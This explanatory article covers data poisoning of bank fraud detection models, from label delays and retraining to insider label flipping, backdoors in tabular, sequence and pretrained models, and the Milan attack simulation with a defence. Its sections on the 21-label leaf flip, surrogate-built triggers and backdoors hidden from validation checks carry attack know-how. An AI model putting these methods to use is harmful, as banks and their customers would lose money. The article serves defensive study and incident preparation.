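# Data poisoning of fraud detection models, and how organisations prepare and rehearse their response

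## How a fraud detection model gets its data, its labels and its updates

Banks and payment firms use machine-learning models to decide, in a fraction of a second, whether to allow or stop each payment. The models learn from past payments labelled "fraud" or "genuine", and score how suspicious each new payment looks. Customers and fraudsters change their habits, so firms retrain their models on recent payments, sometimes every week or two. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of those training payments or their labels so that the next model makes the errors the attacker wants. For example, it might accept one kind of fraudulent transfer and work normally on everything else. To defend against this or rehearse a response, an institution first has to know how a payment becomes a training record, who supplies the label, and how long the label takes to arrive.

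### From payment to decision

When a customer sends €300 from her banking app to an account she has never paid before, the bank receives only a handful of raw fields. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) studied Italian bank transfers for which these fields were the amount, the customer's identifier, the time, the internet address and network of the connection, the session number, and the recipient's account number and country.

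These fields mean little on their own, since €300 late at night is normal for one customer and odd for another. The bank therefore computes aggregated features that compare the payment with the customer's history, such as how many transfers she made to this recipient in the past 24 hours, how much she usually sends, and whether the recipient is new. Paladini and colleagues computed counts, sums, averages and standard deviations over windows from one hour to thirty days, which gave them 174 candidate features, and kept the useful ones. They computed the history from payments recorded as legitimate. A fraudulent payment that the bank has accepted therefore becomes part of the customer's apparent habits immediately, before anyone retrains the model.

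The model turns the features into a score, typically between 0 and 1, and the bank compares the score with a threshold. Some firms set the threshold indirectly, by fixing the share of payments they will intervene on. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes three systems at the payment company Ant International. The first assembles the features and fetches the histories of the card, device and user, the second computes the score, and the third combines the score with the firm's rules to reach a decision. The whole process must finish within 250 milliseconds. The firm intervenes on only 0.5% of payments because every intervention inconveniences legitimate users, as *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains.

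### Where the labels come from, and when

The €300 payment now has a decision but no label. If the model flagged it, an analyst may look at it. Analysts are few, and *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that gives them a small, fixed number of alerts to investigate each day. Their verdicts become labels. The work is slow and repetitive. *FAA Framework* (2025) lists retrieving records, spotting anomalies and documenting evidence among the tasks, and names alert fatigue as one of the main problems. Analysts' labels arrive quickly, but they cover only payments that the existing model flagged.

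The bank depends on its customers for the rest. A customer notices a payment she did not make and complains, or disputes a card charge and gets it reversed (a chargeback). *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that customers vary widely in how closely they watch their accounts, and some rarely look at a statement. *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024) surveyed victims and found that they discovered fraud faster through notifications than by reading statements.

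The label delay is the time between a payment and when its true label is known. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured it on a working system as the time from the first fraud on a card until somebody blocked the card. Only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Han and colleagues report in *TRIDENT-Seq* that chargebacks can come months after the payment. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the delay a blind period, and estimates that six months or more can pass between the first sign of a problem and when true labels confirm it.

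A bank labels each accepted payment "genuine" by default, and the label stands until someone disputes the payment. In the setting that Paladini and colleagues model, staff review only what the system flags, and a fraud that the system accepts enters the database as a legitimate example. The bank seems to have little alternative, since it cannot ring every customer about every payment. But the default label is a guess, and whenever it is wrong, the bank has recorded a fraud as a genuine payment.

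Blocked payments leave a different gap, because no money has moved and nobody has a loss to report. Unless the customer tells the bank whether she made the payment, the bank may never find out if it was right to block it. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. The name comes from a 2017 paper that *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) cites. One remedy is to stop blocking for a while. In the first eight weeks of an online trial in 2026, Ant International let three competing models score payments without acting on the scores, then waited for confirmed outcomes to see which model had ranked the frauds highest. This gives much cleaner labels, but it lets through whatever fraud the models would have stopped.

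### Retraining

At the next update the accumulated payments, with whatever labels they have by then, go into a new training set. Fraud models need this more than most. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, note that users' changing habits force the system to adapt continuously. Paladini and colleagues compared updates every week with updates every two weeks, and gave newer payments more influence through the weight

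w = e^(−t/k),

where t is the payment's age in hours at the time of training and k is 4,380 hours, or half a year. A payment from yesterday counts almost fully, one from six months ago at about 37%, and one from a year ago at about 14%.

The newest payments carry the most weight but have the least reliable labels. If frauds come to light at the pace measured in 2022, about seven in ten of the cards first defrauded the day before an update still appear legitimate on the morning of the update. The bank can leave out the last ten days and wait for complaints to come in, but then the new model gets no training on fraud from that period. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies* describes a compromise in which one classifier learns from analysts' recent verdicts, another learns from the older, delayed labels, and the system takes a weighted average of their scores.

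### An example bank

An invented bank will help to keep the quantities straight. Every two weeks the example bank processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 2,000 are fraud, and then retrains its model. The mean loss from a missed fraud is €500. Its results for one two-week period, with the true labels known, look like this:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
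| Genuine | 4,000 | 994,000 | 998,000 |
| Total | 5,600 | 994,400 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of frauds that the model flags, here 1,600 out of 2,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraud, here 1,600 out of 5,600, or about 29%. An analyst at the example bank therefore sees five genuine payments for every two frauds. The false positive rate is the share of genuine payments that the model flags, here 4,000 out of 998,000, or about 0.4%. The 400 missed frauds cost the bank €200,000.

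This list leaves out accuracy, the share of all payments that the model gets right, because it is misleading when fraud is rare. A rule that accepted every payment would be right about all 998,000 genuine payments and wrong about all 2,000 frauds, giving it an accuracy of 99.8%. The example bank's real model gets 995,600 payments right, or 99.56%. The rule scores higher, even though the bank would lose €1,000,000 every two weeks with it, compared with €200,000 with the model. This is due to class imbalance, where one class outnumbers the other so heavily that errors on the rare class barely affect accuracy.

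Paladini and colleagues faced the same problem, with about 1% fraud in their data. They replaced accuracy with a measure that counts each missed fraud k times, where k is the number of genuine payments per fraud. For the example bank, k is 499. On this fairer measure, the bank's model scores about 90% and the rule that accepts every payment scores 50%.

The example bank's low precision is not unusual, but its 80% recall is high for a bank that flags only 0.56% of its payments. The six systems that Paladini and colleagues built had recall above 90% and precision between roughly 12% and 21%. In the stage of the Ant International trial without blocking, the best model placed just under 30% of the risky transactions among its top 0.5% of scores, and the older tree-based model placed 7%. The best model reached 83% on a synthetic card dataset from IBM. The example bank's recall is therefore closer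 to a laboratory result, which keeps the arithmetic easy but understates how much fraud a real model can miss on an ordinary day.

### Models pretrained on payment histories

Until recently, firms usually trained a separate model for each line of business on that business's own labels. These models were often gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Large payment firms are now building what they call foundation models. They first train a neural network on very many payment histories without fraud labels (pretraining), then adjust it to a particular task with a smaller set of labelled payments (fine-tuning).

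Visa has described two such models, in *TransactionGPT* (2025) and *TREASURE* (2025). TREASURE learns by predicting the attributes of a customer's next transaction, including the merchant and the amount. Its published results came from offline tests, and it had yet to be fully deployed. PRAGMA, which *CADENCE* (2026) summarises, learned by filling in hidden parts of 24 billion banking events from 26 million users. Ant International's network splits each customer's history in two. Given the older part, it learns to pick out the summary of what that customer did next from the summaries of customers with similar levels of activity.

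Pretraining is attractive because fraud labels are scarce. Han and colleagues report in *TRIDENT-Seq* that, for a wallet business with only 732 fraud examples in its training data, the pretrained network fine-tuned on a tenth of the labels (76 frauds) beat the same network trained from scratch on all of them. In the trial on live payments, the company's larger model had an overall loss rate 37.9% lower than periodically refitted trees with the same intervention budget. These are the company's own figures, and it has withheld the details of the architecture and training data. The trees were still handling about a third of the trial's payments.

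This change reduces some poisoning risks and increases others. Pretraining uses no labels, so wrong labels cannot harm it, though a corrupted payment history still could. Several businesses may also start from copies of one pretrained network and inherit the same flaw. Each label matters more in fine-tuning. Han and colleagues weight the two classes so that all frauds together count as much as all genuine payments together. If the example bank did this, a single record labelled "fraud" would weigh as much as 499 labelled "genuine". A few records wrongly labelled "fraud" could then do damage out of proportion to their share of the data.

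### Poisoning, evasion and drift

Security specialists commonly use the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides attacks by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or altering records. Evasion happens after deployment, when the attacker crafts a payment so that the model misclassifies it, without changing the model.

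Drift is change over time in genuine payments or in fraud that makes a model less accurate, as when customers start using a new payment method or fraudsters take up a new trick. It can happen without anyone tampering with the training data. Retraining on recent data corrects drift, but recent data is also where any poisoned records would be.

A single payment can serve as both evasion and poisoning, since a fraud that today's model misses may be labelled genuine and used to train the next one. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Lunghi and colleagues, one of whom works at the payment processor Worldline, doubt that outsiders could inject enough transactions to shift a model trained on a large processor's volume, and regard evasion as the more pressing risk. Paladini and colleagues built their study around the risk of poisoning instead.

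*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), whose framework inspired NIST's classification, distinguishes three aims of poisoning attacks.

**General degradation**, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes the model worse on everything until it is no longer worth using. If the example bank's recall fell from 80% to 50%, the bank would miss 600 more frauds every two weeks. NIST notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually catches these attacks, although the bank would first have to wait for its labels.

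**Targeted poisoning** makes the model make mistakes on chosen cases without affecting the rest. The cases may be a few individual payments or a whole subpopulation, such as transfers of one type to one country. If the example bank misses 100 more frauds, all in one such group, it loses an extra €50,000 per period, recall falls from 80% to 75%, and accuracy falls from 99.56% to 99.55%.

A **backdoor** is a learned rule that makes the model accept any payment carrying a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The attacker must first get the trigger into the training data with the wrong label, then later send payments that carry it. In between, the model can pass every routine test, because none of the test payments contains the trigger.

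NIST also distinguishes attackers who can set the labels of their records from those who cannot. In a bank, this depends largely on whether the attacker has access to the training data. An employee or supplier with write access may be able to change a label directly, while an outside fraudster can only submit payments, which the bank then labels.

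## Corruption by someone who can change the training data

An attacker usually cannot reach an existing training database directly, as Biggio, Nelson and Laskov noted in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), an early paper on data poisoning. In the real incidents that Cinà and colleagues list, members of the public instead fed bad material to systems that accept public input, as when users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make offensive statements. None of these incidents involved a bank. A bank should still plan for an attacker with write access, because a very small number of well-chosen changes may be enough to corrupt a model, and because more people and firms have such access than one might expect.

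### Who has access, and what traces they leave

In the simplest case, a dishonest fraud analyst marks fraudulent activity as legitimate, and her verdict becomes a training label. The case system records her name and the time. A later complaint from the customer would contradict the label, but if the customer is an accomplice and does not complain, the only trace is a case file whose evidence does not support the verdict.

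A data engineer can do more. She can relabel or delete many records at once, which a database audit log will show if it was running and she cannot edit it. She could also change the query that assembles the training set so that it drops certain disputes. The records in the database would then be unchanged and correctly labelled, but the code history would show the change and the training set would be slightly smaller than it should be.

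An intruder who steals an employee's password can do whatever that employee can, and the audit log records it under the employee's name. The bank has to look for other signs, such as a login from an unfamiliar device or an analyst's account opening cases outside her queue. Intrusion into the labelling tool is harder to trace. As *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) points out, someone who can modify the tool's interface or scripts can change stored labels without touching the underlying data. For example, an analyst clicks "fraud", but the tool stores "genuine" under her name. The mismatch between that label and her written notes, which still describe a fraud, may be the only evidence.

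Suppliers can corrupt data before a bank receives it. A bank may buy lists of known fraudulent accounts, or pay a contractor to label disputed payments. If someone at the supplier alters the labels, the bank's logs record an ordinary delivery from the usual sender. A checksum (a short code computed from a file) can prove that the file arrived as sent, but not that its contents were right. The bank can find the corruption only by comparing the delivery with an independent source, such as its own customers' complaints.

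Poisoning is harder to detect when an organisation buys a model instead of data. Cinà and colleagues distinguish between users who fine-tune a downloaded model and users who outsource the entire training to a third party. Users who outsource training can test the finished model's accuracy but cannot see how it was trained. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, note that methods which search the training records for poison are hardly applicable here, since a dishonest trainer will not hand over the poisoned records. A supplier could also change the training code or edit the model's parameters directly. This is not strictly data poisoning, but a bank that receives such a model faces much the same incident.

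When institutions train a model together, any of them can corrupt it. In federated learning, several banks train one model without pooling their payment data. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends the resulting parameter changes to a coordinator, who averages them and returns a new shared model. A dishonest member can corrupt its own records or the update it sends. The others cannot inspect its payments, because the scheme is designed to keep them private, so they have to look for an update that differs from the rest. They may still miss an attack spread across several members. Pleiter and colleagues describe earlier research on loan data that split a backdoor's trigger among several participants, so that no single one contributed all of it.

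Access controls and reconciliation, which a later section covers, can close some of these routes. The damage a person can do through each route depends on what she can change and how well she can predict the effect.

### Poisoning as an optimisation problem in two levels

Training a model is itself an optimisation problem. The bank's software searches for the parameter values that give the smallest error on the training data. An attacker who knows this can reason one step ahead and choose changes to the data so that the bank's own training produces the model she wants. Researchers call this a bilevel, or two-level, problem. With symbols adapted from Cinà and colleagues, it looks like this:

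maximise E_attack(V, θ*(δ)) over all δ in Δ,

where θ*(δ) is the θ that minimises E_train(D(δ), θ).

The symbols mean the following:

- D is the clean training set. For the example bank, this is 1,000,000 payments with their labels.
- δ (small delta) is one set of changes to the data, such as "relabel these 21 frauds as genuine". D(δ) is the training set after those changes.
- Δ (capital delta) is the collection of all the changes the attacker is able to make. For an analyst it covers only the labels of alerts she can open. For an engineer with full write access it covers almost everything.
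- θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters. In a decision tree these are the splits and the scores at the ends of the branches.
- E_train is the error on the training data, which the bank minimises. θ*(δ) is the result of that minimisation, in other words the model the bank will end up with if the attacker makes the changes δ.
- V is the set of payments on which the attacker wants mistakes, and E_attack is the model's error on them, judged by their true labels.

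The bank solves the problem on the lower line without knowing that anyone has changed D. The attacker solves the problem on the upper line and can influence θ only by changing the data.

The three aims of poisoning differ in the choice of V. For general degradation, V is a representative sample of all payments. For targeted poisoning, it is one group of payments, such as transfers to a particular country. For a backdoor, it consists of fraudulent payments that carry the trigger. An attacker who wants to stay hidden must also keep the error on all other payments about the same, since the bank would otherwise reject the model before using it.

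Solving this exactly is infeasible, because the attacker has to train a model to evaluate a single δ, and there are about 2 × 10^106 ways to pick 21 labels out of a million. Attackers therefore use approximate methods. *Data poisoning in action*, a report by F-Secure researcher Samuel Marchal on fraudulent orders at a web shop, used gradient ascent. The method starts with an arbitrary poisoned record, computes which small change to it would increase the error on V, makes that change and repeats.

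Gradient ascent needs a model that responds smoothly to small changes, such as logistic regression or a neural network. It can't be applied directly to a decision tree, where raising an amount from €299 to €300 either has no effect or sends the payment down another branch. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) got around this by computing their trigger on a neural network and then using it to poison the training data of a boosted-tree model. Such a substitute model, called a surrogate, lets an attacker work without knowing the real model. A surrogate may be unnecessary for an insider, or for members of a shared training scheme, who receive the model as a reward for taking part.

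### Label flipping on one leaf

In label flipping, the simplest form of poisoning, the attacker changes the labels on training records and nothing else. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, mentions that this works well on spam filters, because relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate mail noticeably lowers the detection rate. Fraud detection has the same structure, since somebody wants the rare class (fraud) to pass as the common one (legitimate transactions).

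A single decision tree shows the effect most clearly. The tree sorts payments by a series of yes-or-no questions, for example whether the recipient is new and whether the amount exceeds €250. Payments with the same answers end up in the same leaf, and the leaf's score is the share of its training payments that carry the label "fraud". Suppose that one leaf of the example bank's tree holds 120 frauds and 80 genuine payments, and that the bank blocks any payment scoring 0.5 or more. Someone now relabels some of the frauds as genuine:

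| Frauds relabelled | Labelled "fraud" | Labelled "genuine" | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 80 | 0.600 | Block |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 0.500 | Block |
| 21 | 99 | 101 | 0.495 | Accept |

With 21 changes, the bank accepts every payment in this leaf instead of blocking them all. If the next two weeks bring the same mix of payments, it accepts 120 frauds it would have stopped, at a cost of €60,000, and its recall falls from 80% to 74%. It also blocks 80 fewer genuine payments.

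The 21 records are 0.0021% of the training set and about 1% of the frauds. The number of recorded frauds drops from 2,000 to 1,979, which would not stand out because chance alone would typically move the total by about 45 from one period to the next, if frauds occur independently.

Relabelling takes fewer changes than inserting records because each relabelled record removes one fraud from the count and adds one genuine payment. Someone who could only insert new records labelled "genuine" would need 41 of them to bring the score to 120/241, or 0.498.

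The attacker would need only modest access. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks* describes an attacker by the share of the training data she can write to and the share of those labels she can flip. If the current model already blocked the payments in this leaf, their labels came from the alert queue. An analyst who could open all 5,600 alerts would have access to 0.56% of the training data and would have to falsify fewer than four alerts in a thousand. A supervisor who rechecked 100 alerts at random would most likely find no false ones.

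### Why many trees are harder to move

A bank would combine many trees rather than run a single tree of this kind. A random forest averages the scores of many trees, each trained on a different random portion of the payments and fields. In gradient-boosted trees, too, a payment's score depends on leaves in many trees. The 21 relabelled frauds fall in the same leaf of one tree, but in another tree, which splits on other fields, they may be spread over a dozen leaves, and other payments may outnumber them in each.

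Suppose the example bank averaged 100 trees that all give the payment a score of 0.60, and that the relabelling lowers the score to 0.495 in 30 of them. The average is then 0.5685, and the bank still blocks the payment. The average would fall below 0.5 only if the same drop occurred in at least 96 trees. Retraining also chooses the splits again, so the original leaf may no longer exist.

Experiments on general corruption are consistent with this. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) corrupted 24 classification datasets in several ways. Wrong labels injected near the boundary between classes reduced the average accuracy of XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, from 86.2% to 84.0%. The loss is modest, but accuracy averaged over whole datasets would not reveal a much larger loss in one small group of payments.

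The arithmetic of the leaf still describes a real danger when the relabelled frauds have something in common. If all 21 went to the same recipient, or share an unusual combination of fields, any tree that splits on those fields can collect them in one leaf. Boosting may even help the attacker, because each new tree concentrates on the records that earlier trees got wrong, and these records contradict what those trees learned about fraud. Limits on the size of the leaves and the number of trees reduce this effect but don't remove it. An ensemble averages out scattered false labels, but it can learn a pattern in false labels as it would learn a real change in customers' habits.

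### Simple and complex models

F-Secure's experiment compares the two effects directly. The surviving online copy of the report is undated, but Vumetric's security news archive (2021) dates a press version, Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms*, to 24 May 2021. Marchal generated 200 artificial data points with two features and two classes. He trained a logistic regression, which separates the classes with a straight line, and a support vector machine (SVM) with a curved boundary. Then he added poisoned points computed by gradient ascent.

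The attack aimed at general degradation cut the straight-line model's accuracy from 91.5% to 53%, barely better than a coin toss, and the SVM's from 95% to 81.5%. The SVM's curved boundary could bend around the false points and remain correct elsewhere. Help Net Security reports that the attack used 100 poisoned points, but it gives 56% for the simpler model and calls it linear regression.

The ranking was reversed when the aim was to change the prediction for one chosen point. The SVM needed 12 poisoned points and the logistic regression 21. The SVM's flexible boundary can change around one small region, whereas the logistic regression's straight boundary has to move as a whole, which misclassifies many clean points. F-Secure calls this a backdoor, but "targeted poisoning" is a better description because there was no trigger that could be attached to other points.

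The experiment is tiny, and the shares of data it corrupts would be very large for a bank. Twelve of 200 points is 6%, which would be 60,000 payments in the example bank's training set. The experiment is useful mainly for the comparison. Fraud models are usually of the flexible type, so a bank should expect them to withstand random bad labels fairly well and to be more exposed to an attack on a narrow group of payments.

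An attacker with enough access can still severely degrade a model's general performance. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), poisoning cut an insurance-fraud model's recall from 88% to 47% and its accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%. This result might suit a saboteur but would not suit a thief, because a model that gets a quarter of its cases wrong will not stay in use for long.

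### Backdoors in tables

Most research on backdoors used images, where a trigger might be a small sticker in the corner of a photograph. In payment data, a trigger has to be some combination of field values, and the fields have different units and ranges.

Pleiter and colleagues tested whether this prevents backdoors. They used four main datasets, including one of loan records, and three transformers, which are neural networks that can relate each field to all the others. They put the trigger in one to three fields of some training rows and gave those rows the label they wanted the model to predict. With 3% of the rows poisoned, the model gave nearly all triggered test rows that label whichever field held the trigger, with one exception. Accuracy on clean rows hardly changed. Most of the attacks also worked on XGBoost.

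Some of the triggers used values outside a field's normal range, which a range check would catch. Others combined values that are each common but never appear together in a clean row, so checking one field at a time would miss them. In another variant, the labels were also correct. The trigger appeared only in rows that already belonged to the attacker's chosen class, so the model learned to associate it with that class. On the loan data this needed about twice as many poisoned rows, and it failed on some other combinations of model and data. Where it works, verifying every label in the training set would not prevent the backdoor.

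Percentages from such studies are hard to apply to a bank. For the example bank, 3% would be 30,000 payments, or 15 times the number of frauds, and nobody could add that many unnoticed. But on a dataset about forest cover, 37 poisoned rows, or 0.01%, were enough for one of the networks. The number required depends on the data, the model and the trigger, so a bank would have to run the experiment on a copy of its own model to learn its exposure.

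Tajalli and colleagues later designed triggers that can use any type of field, including categories such as occupation, and tested them on five datasets with XGBoost and three neural networks. With 1% of the rows poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most cases. They also uploaded poisoned data to Google's AutoML service, which trains models automatically. The attack succeeded at least 97% of the time on all five datasets, and the service gave no warning.

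One of the five datasets contains 284,807 real card payments, so the test on it is the closest of the five to fraud detection. When the attackers wanted triggered payments to pass as genuine, the reported success rate was about 99.9%. But 99.8% of the payments in the dataset are genuine. If the test applied the trigger to both genuine and fraudulent payments, a clean model that ignored the trigger would have scored almost as high, and the figure would be weak evidence of how many frauds got through.

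The results of the reverse attack, which makes triggered payments look like fraud, are convincing on this point, because a clean model would flag hardly any of these payments and the poisoned models flagged nearly all of them. An attacker could use it to block a competitor's customers, but not to steal. It would also be easy to notice, because frauds make up only 0.2% of the data, and labelling a further 1% as fraud would multiply the recorded fraud rate by about six.

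Routine retraining can weaken a backdoor, but a bank cannot rely on it to remove one. Tajalli and colleagues simulated drift by shifting the values in a quarter of the columns, then retrained two of the networks on data that included the shifted rows. Across two datasets, the attack's success rate dropped to 19% and 24% for one network, but stayed at 99% and 92% for the other.

### Backdoors in transaction sequences

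A trigger can also be hidden in a sequence of payments, rather than in the fields of a single payment. In *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024) studied models that read a customer's history as a sequence of merchant category codes, the standard numbers for types of shop, such as bakeries or petrol stations. They used three public datasets of bank customers. The models predicted whether a customer would leave the bank, which of two age groups the customer belonged to, and whether the customer was married.

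The basic attack added one or two rare codes to the end of 10% of the training sequences and reversed those sequences' labels. Someone who later made purchases with those codes could reverse the model's prediction. Many of the poisoned models responded to these codes and still performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary customers, but in some runs the backdoor did not work at all.

Ermilova and colleagues focused mainly on concealment. They assumed that a bank checks a new model by comparing its predictions with a trusted model's on a set-aside group of customers, and they looked for backdoors that would pass this check. One version changed only the parameters representing two rare codes, so the poisoned model made the same predictions as the clean one for customers who had never used those codes. On the marital-status data, it gave the attacker's answer for 82% to 86% of triggered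 sequences, compared with roughly 37% for a model that ignored the trigger. It worked less reliably on the other two datasets.

Another version had three output layers. One gave genuine predictions, one gave false predictions, and the third detected the trigger and switched between the other two. The detector was about 99% accurate.

Both designs require control over the model's parameters or structure, so a supplier or outsourced trainer could use them, but an analyst who can only edit labels could not. An engineer who inspected the second design would find two output layers that should not be there. More importantly, the study did not test fraud detection, and even its clean models were right only 55% to 64% of the time on classes of nearly equal size. A backdoor can more easily succeed in a model that is wrong so often. The study makes it plausible that someone could hide a trigger in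 a payment history, but it does not show that the trigger would work against a strong fraud model.

### Graphs and pretrained models

Some fraud detectors use a graph in which accounts, cards and devices are nodes joined by links. A graph neural network scores each node partly by its neighbours, which helps it find gangs that share devices or recipients. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) studied evasion of such detectors rather than poisoning, for much the same reason as Lunghi and colleagues, the large volume of training data. That volume is less of an obstacle to an engineer who can edit the table of links.

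Research on graphs in general suggests that an attacker can poison a graph without using false labels. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a backdoor planted by an attacker who can attach new nodes and links but cannot change labels or existing nodes and links. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) tested a detection method against nine graph backdoors on four datasets, and reports that attackers had to accept either a low success rate or visible distortions in the graph. Neither result comes from a working fraud detector.

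Attackers can corrupt the predictions of some pretrained models for tables without any retraining. Two recent ones, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, do not need their parameters adjusted to a new task. The user supplies labelled example rows, called the context, and the row to be judged, and the model infers the answer from the examples. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) poisoned this context in two datasets of computer network traffic, where the task was to separate attacks from harmless connections.

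With just ten poisoned rows in a context of 2,000, between 96% and 100% of the attacks that carried the trigger passed as harmless, and accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed close to perfect. Plain label flipping did much less damage. With 10% of the labels flipped, both models stayed above 99% accuracy on one dataset, and at 20% one of them fell to 88%. Nassiri and colleagues also tested an attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context. Filling up to 20% of the context with the rows closest to the opposite class made no systematic difference, though other ways of choosing the rows might do more harm.

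The same study reports that the backdoor never worked on XGBoost, but the XGBoost model was a control trained only on clean data, so this result does not show that boosted trees are safer. The trigger was also artificial, with values far outside the normal range, and a check on incoming rows should catch it.

A bank that used such a model to score payments would need to protect the context as carefully as a training set, even if nobody there called it a training set. If staff refreshed the examples every day, a poisoned row would take effect the same day instead of at the next two-weekly update. Recovery would be easier, however, because the model's parameters never change. Once the bank had found and deleted the poisoned rows, the backdoor would be gone.

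## Corruption from outside, through fraud the bank accepts as genuine

An outside fraudster can corrupt a bank's training data without access to the database. When the model accepts a fraudulent payment and nobody complains, the bank records the payment as genuine and uses it to train the next model. If the fraudster then sends slightly larger payments, each success may make the next one look more normal. Researchers at the Politecnico di Milano simulated this process using real bank transfer data and found that very few false records led to large losses. Other specialists doubt that outsiders could make it work at a large payment firm, and the public record of incidents provides little evidence either way.

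### How an accepted fraud changes what looks normal

Suppose a customer of the example bank has made ten transfers in the past month, averaging €300, all to people she had paid before. A thief who controls her account sends €600 to a new recipient, and the model accepts it.

Her average transfer immediately rises to €327, and the thief's account no longer counts as a new recipient. If he sends €700 the next day, the payment is €373 above her average instead of €400. The model has not changed, but both inputs now make the payment look less suspicious.

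The model itself changes only at the next update. The €600 payment enters the training set labelled as genuine, which slightly lowers the fraud scores of similar payments for all the bank's customers.

An outsider has to work in steps because he cannot place records wherever he likes. In the leaf with 120 frauds and 80 genuine payments, 41 extra records labelled "genuine" would have changed the decision. But the bank blocks every payment in that leaf, so he cannot get those 41 accepted. He has to start with payments that the model already lets through and hope that each update moves the boundary towards the payments he wants accepted.

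### The Milan experiment

Paladini and colleagues used a dataset of 475,767 transfers by 58,508 customers of an Italian bank between October 2014 and February 2015. The legitimate transfers were real, but at most 627 of the roughly 4,800 frauds (about 1% of the total) were. The researchers generated the other frauds with a procedure that banking experts had validated.

They built six detection systems: a logistic regression, an SVM, a neural network, a random forest, XGBoost, and an "active learning" system that combined the random forest with a network trained to spot unusual payments. They retrained each system every week or every two weeks during two simulated months.

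The simulated attacker had thirty victims, chosen at random. Malware on their devices let him watch their payments and send transfers in their names. He drafted transfers that resembled each victim's habits and tested them on a surrogate model, which he had trained on the same bank's transfers from 2012 and 2013. He sent only the drafts that the surrogate accepted. If the bank's system flagged even one of his transfers from a victim's account, the bank froze the account. Otherwise he waited for the bank to retrain its system and then tried to take more.

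At the lowest of three levels of knowledge, the attacker had only some of the victims' past payments. At the middle level, he also knew which features the bank computed and when it retrained its model. At the highest, he knew everything, including the training data and the exact model. The researchers also varied how aggressively he increased the amounts he stole, and averaged three runs of each combination.

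At the two lower levels of knowledge, the attacker stole between €41,995 and €388,342. The surrogate rejected about nine in ten of his drafts, and the bank's system accepted 49% to 83% of those he sent. By the end, the bank had flagged at least one fraud against 53% to 91% of the victims. Many of these victims had already lost money, since the median time to detection ranged from about three to sixteen days.

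Knowing the features and the update schedule gave the attacker no consistent advantage, so a bank gains little by keeping its feature list secret. Knowing the exact model helped far more. With full knowledge he stole up to €1,029,231, and no system detected him. This follows from the design, because an attacker with an exact copy of the model can discard every payment it would flag. Paladini and colleagues consider such knowledge hardly achievable in practice, though a dishonest insider or model supplier might come close.

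The number of false records was tiny, though the printed results make this easy to miss. The column for the poisoning rate carries the heading "10⁻⁴" and contains entries such as 114.89%. The two have to be multiplied:

114.89% × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 0.0115% (lowest value without a defence)

425.81% × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 0.0426% (highest value without a defence)

Corrupted records therefore made up roughly 0.01% to 0.04% of all transactions, or about 55 to 203 transfers spread over thirty accounts and two months. A check on the overall fraud rate would not reveal them.

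### Training on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence in which the bank trains its model on artificial frauds that imitate payments an attacker might make. At each update, the bank first trains a preliminary model. It then takes random genuine transfers, keeps the amount and the time, and replaces details a thief would find hard to copy, such as the recipient and the internet connection. In one example, a €3,100 transfer to an Italian account became a €3,100 transfer to a Spanish account from another network. The bank runs these artificial frauds through the preliminary model and keeps the ones the model wrongly accepts. It labels them "fraud", puts them into the training set in place of the originals, and trains the final model.

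The table gives the lowest and highest sums stolen across the attacker's strategies, in thousands of euros, with updates every two weeks.

| System | Limited knowledge, no defence | Limited knowledge, with defence | Full knowledge, no defence | Full knowledge, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 47–63 | 18–61 | 213–328 | 170–241 |
| Logistic regression | 188–388 | 29–124 | 362–871 | 231–361 |
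| Neural network | 218–310 | 22–164 | 461–555 | 227–378 |
| Random forest | 42–105 | 0–30 | 265–347 | 65–127 |
| SVM | 187–350 | 1–96 | 836–1,029 | 162–308 |
| XGBoost | 117–265 | 0–3 | 363–468 | 76–146 |

With limited knowledge, losses fell by between 13% and 100% in 35 of the 36 combinations of system, knowledge and strategy. In the other combination, the active learning system lost €61,491 instead of €46,622, or 31.89% more. The paper's introduction gives 31.89% as the smallest reduction, but its detailed results show that it was an increase. With full knowledge, losses fell by 18% to 84%.

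The defence mainly stops first attempts. In one of the limited-knowledge cases, a thief who got past the defended SVM increased his takings by an average of 256% a week, compared with 83% without the defence. The total loss still fell by 68% because he was left with so few victims.

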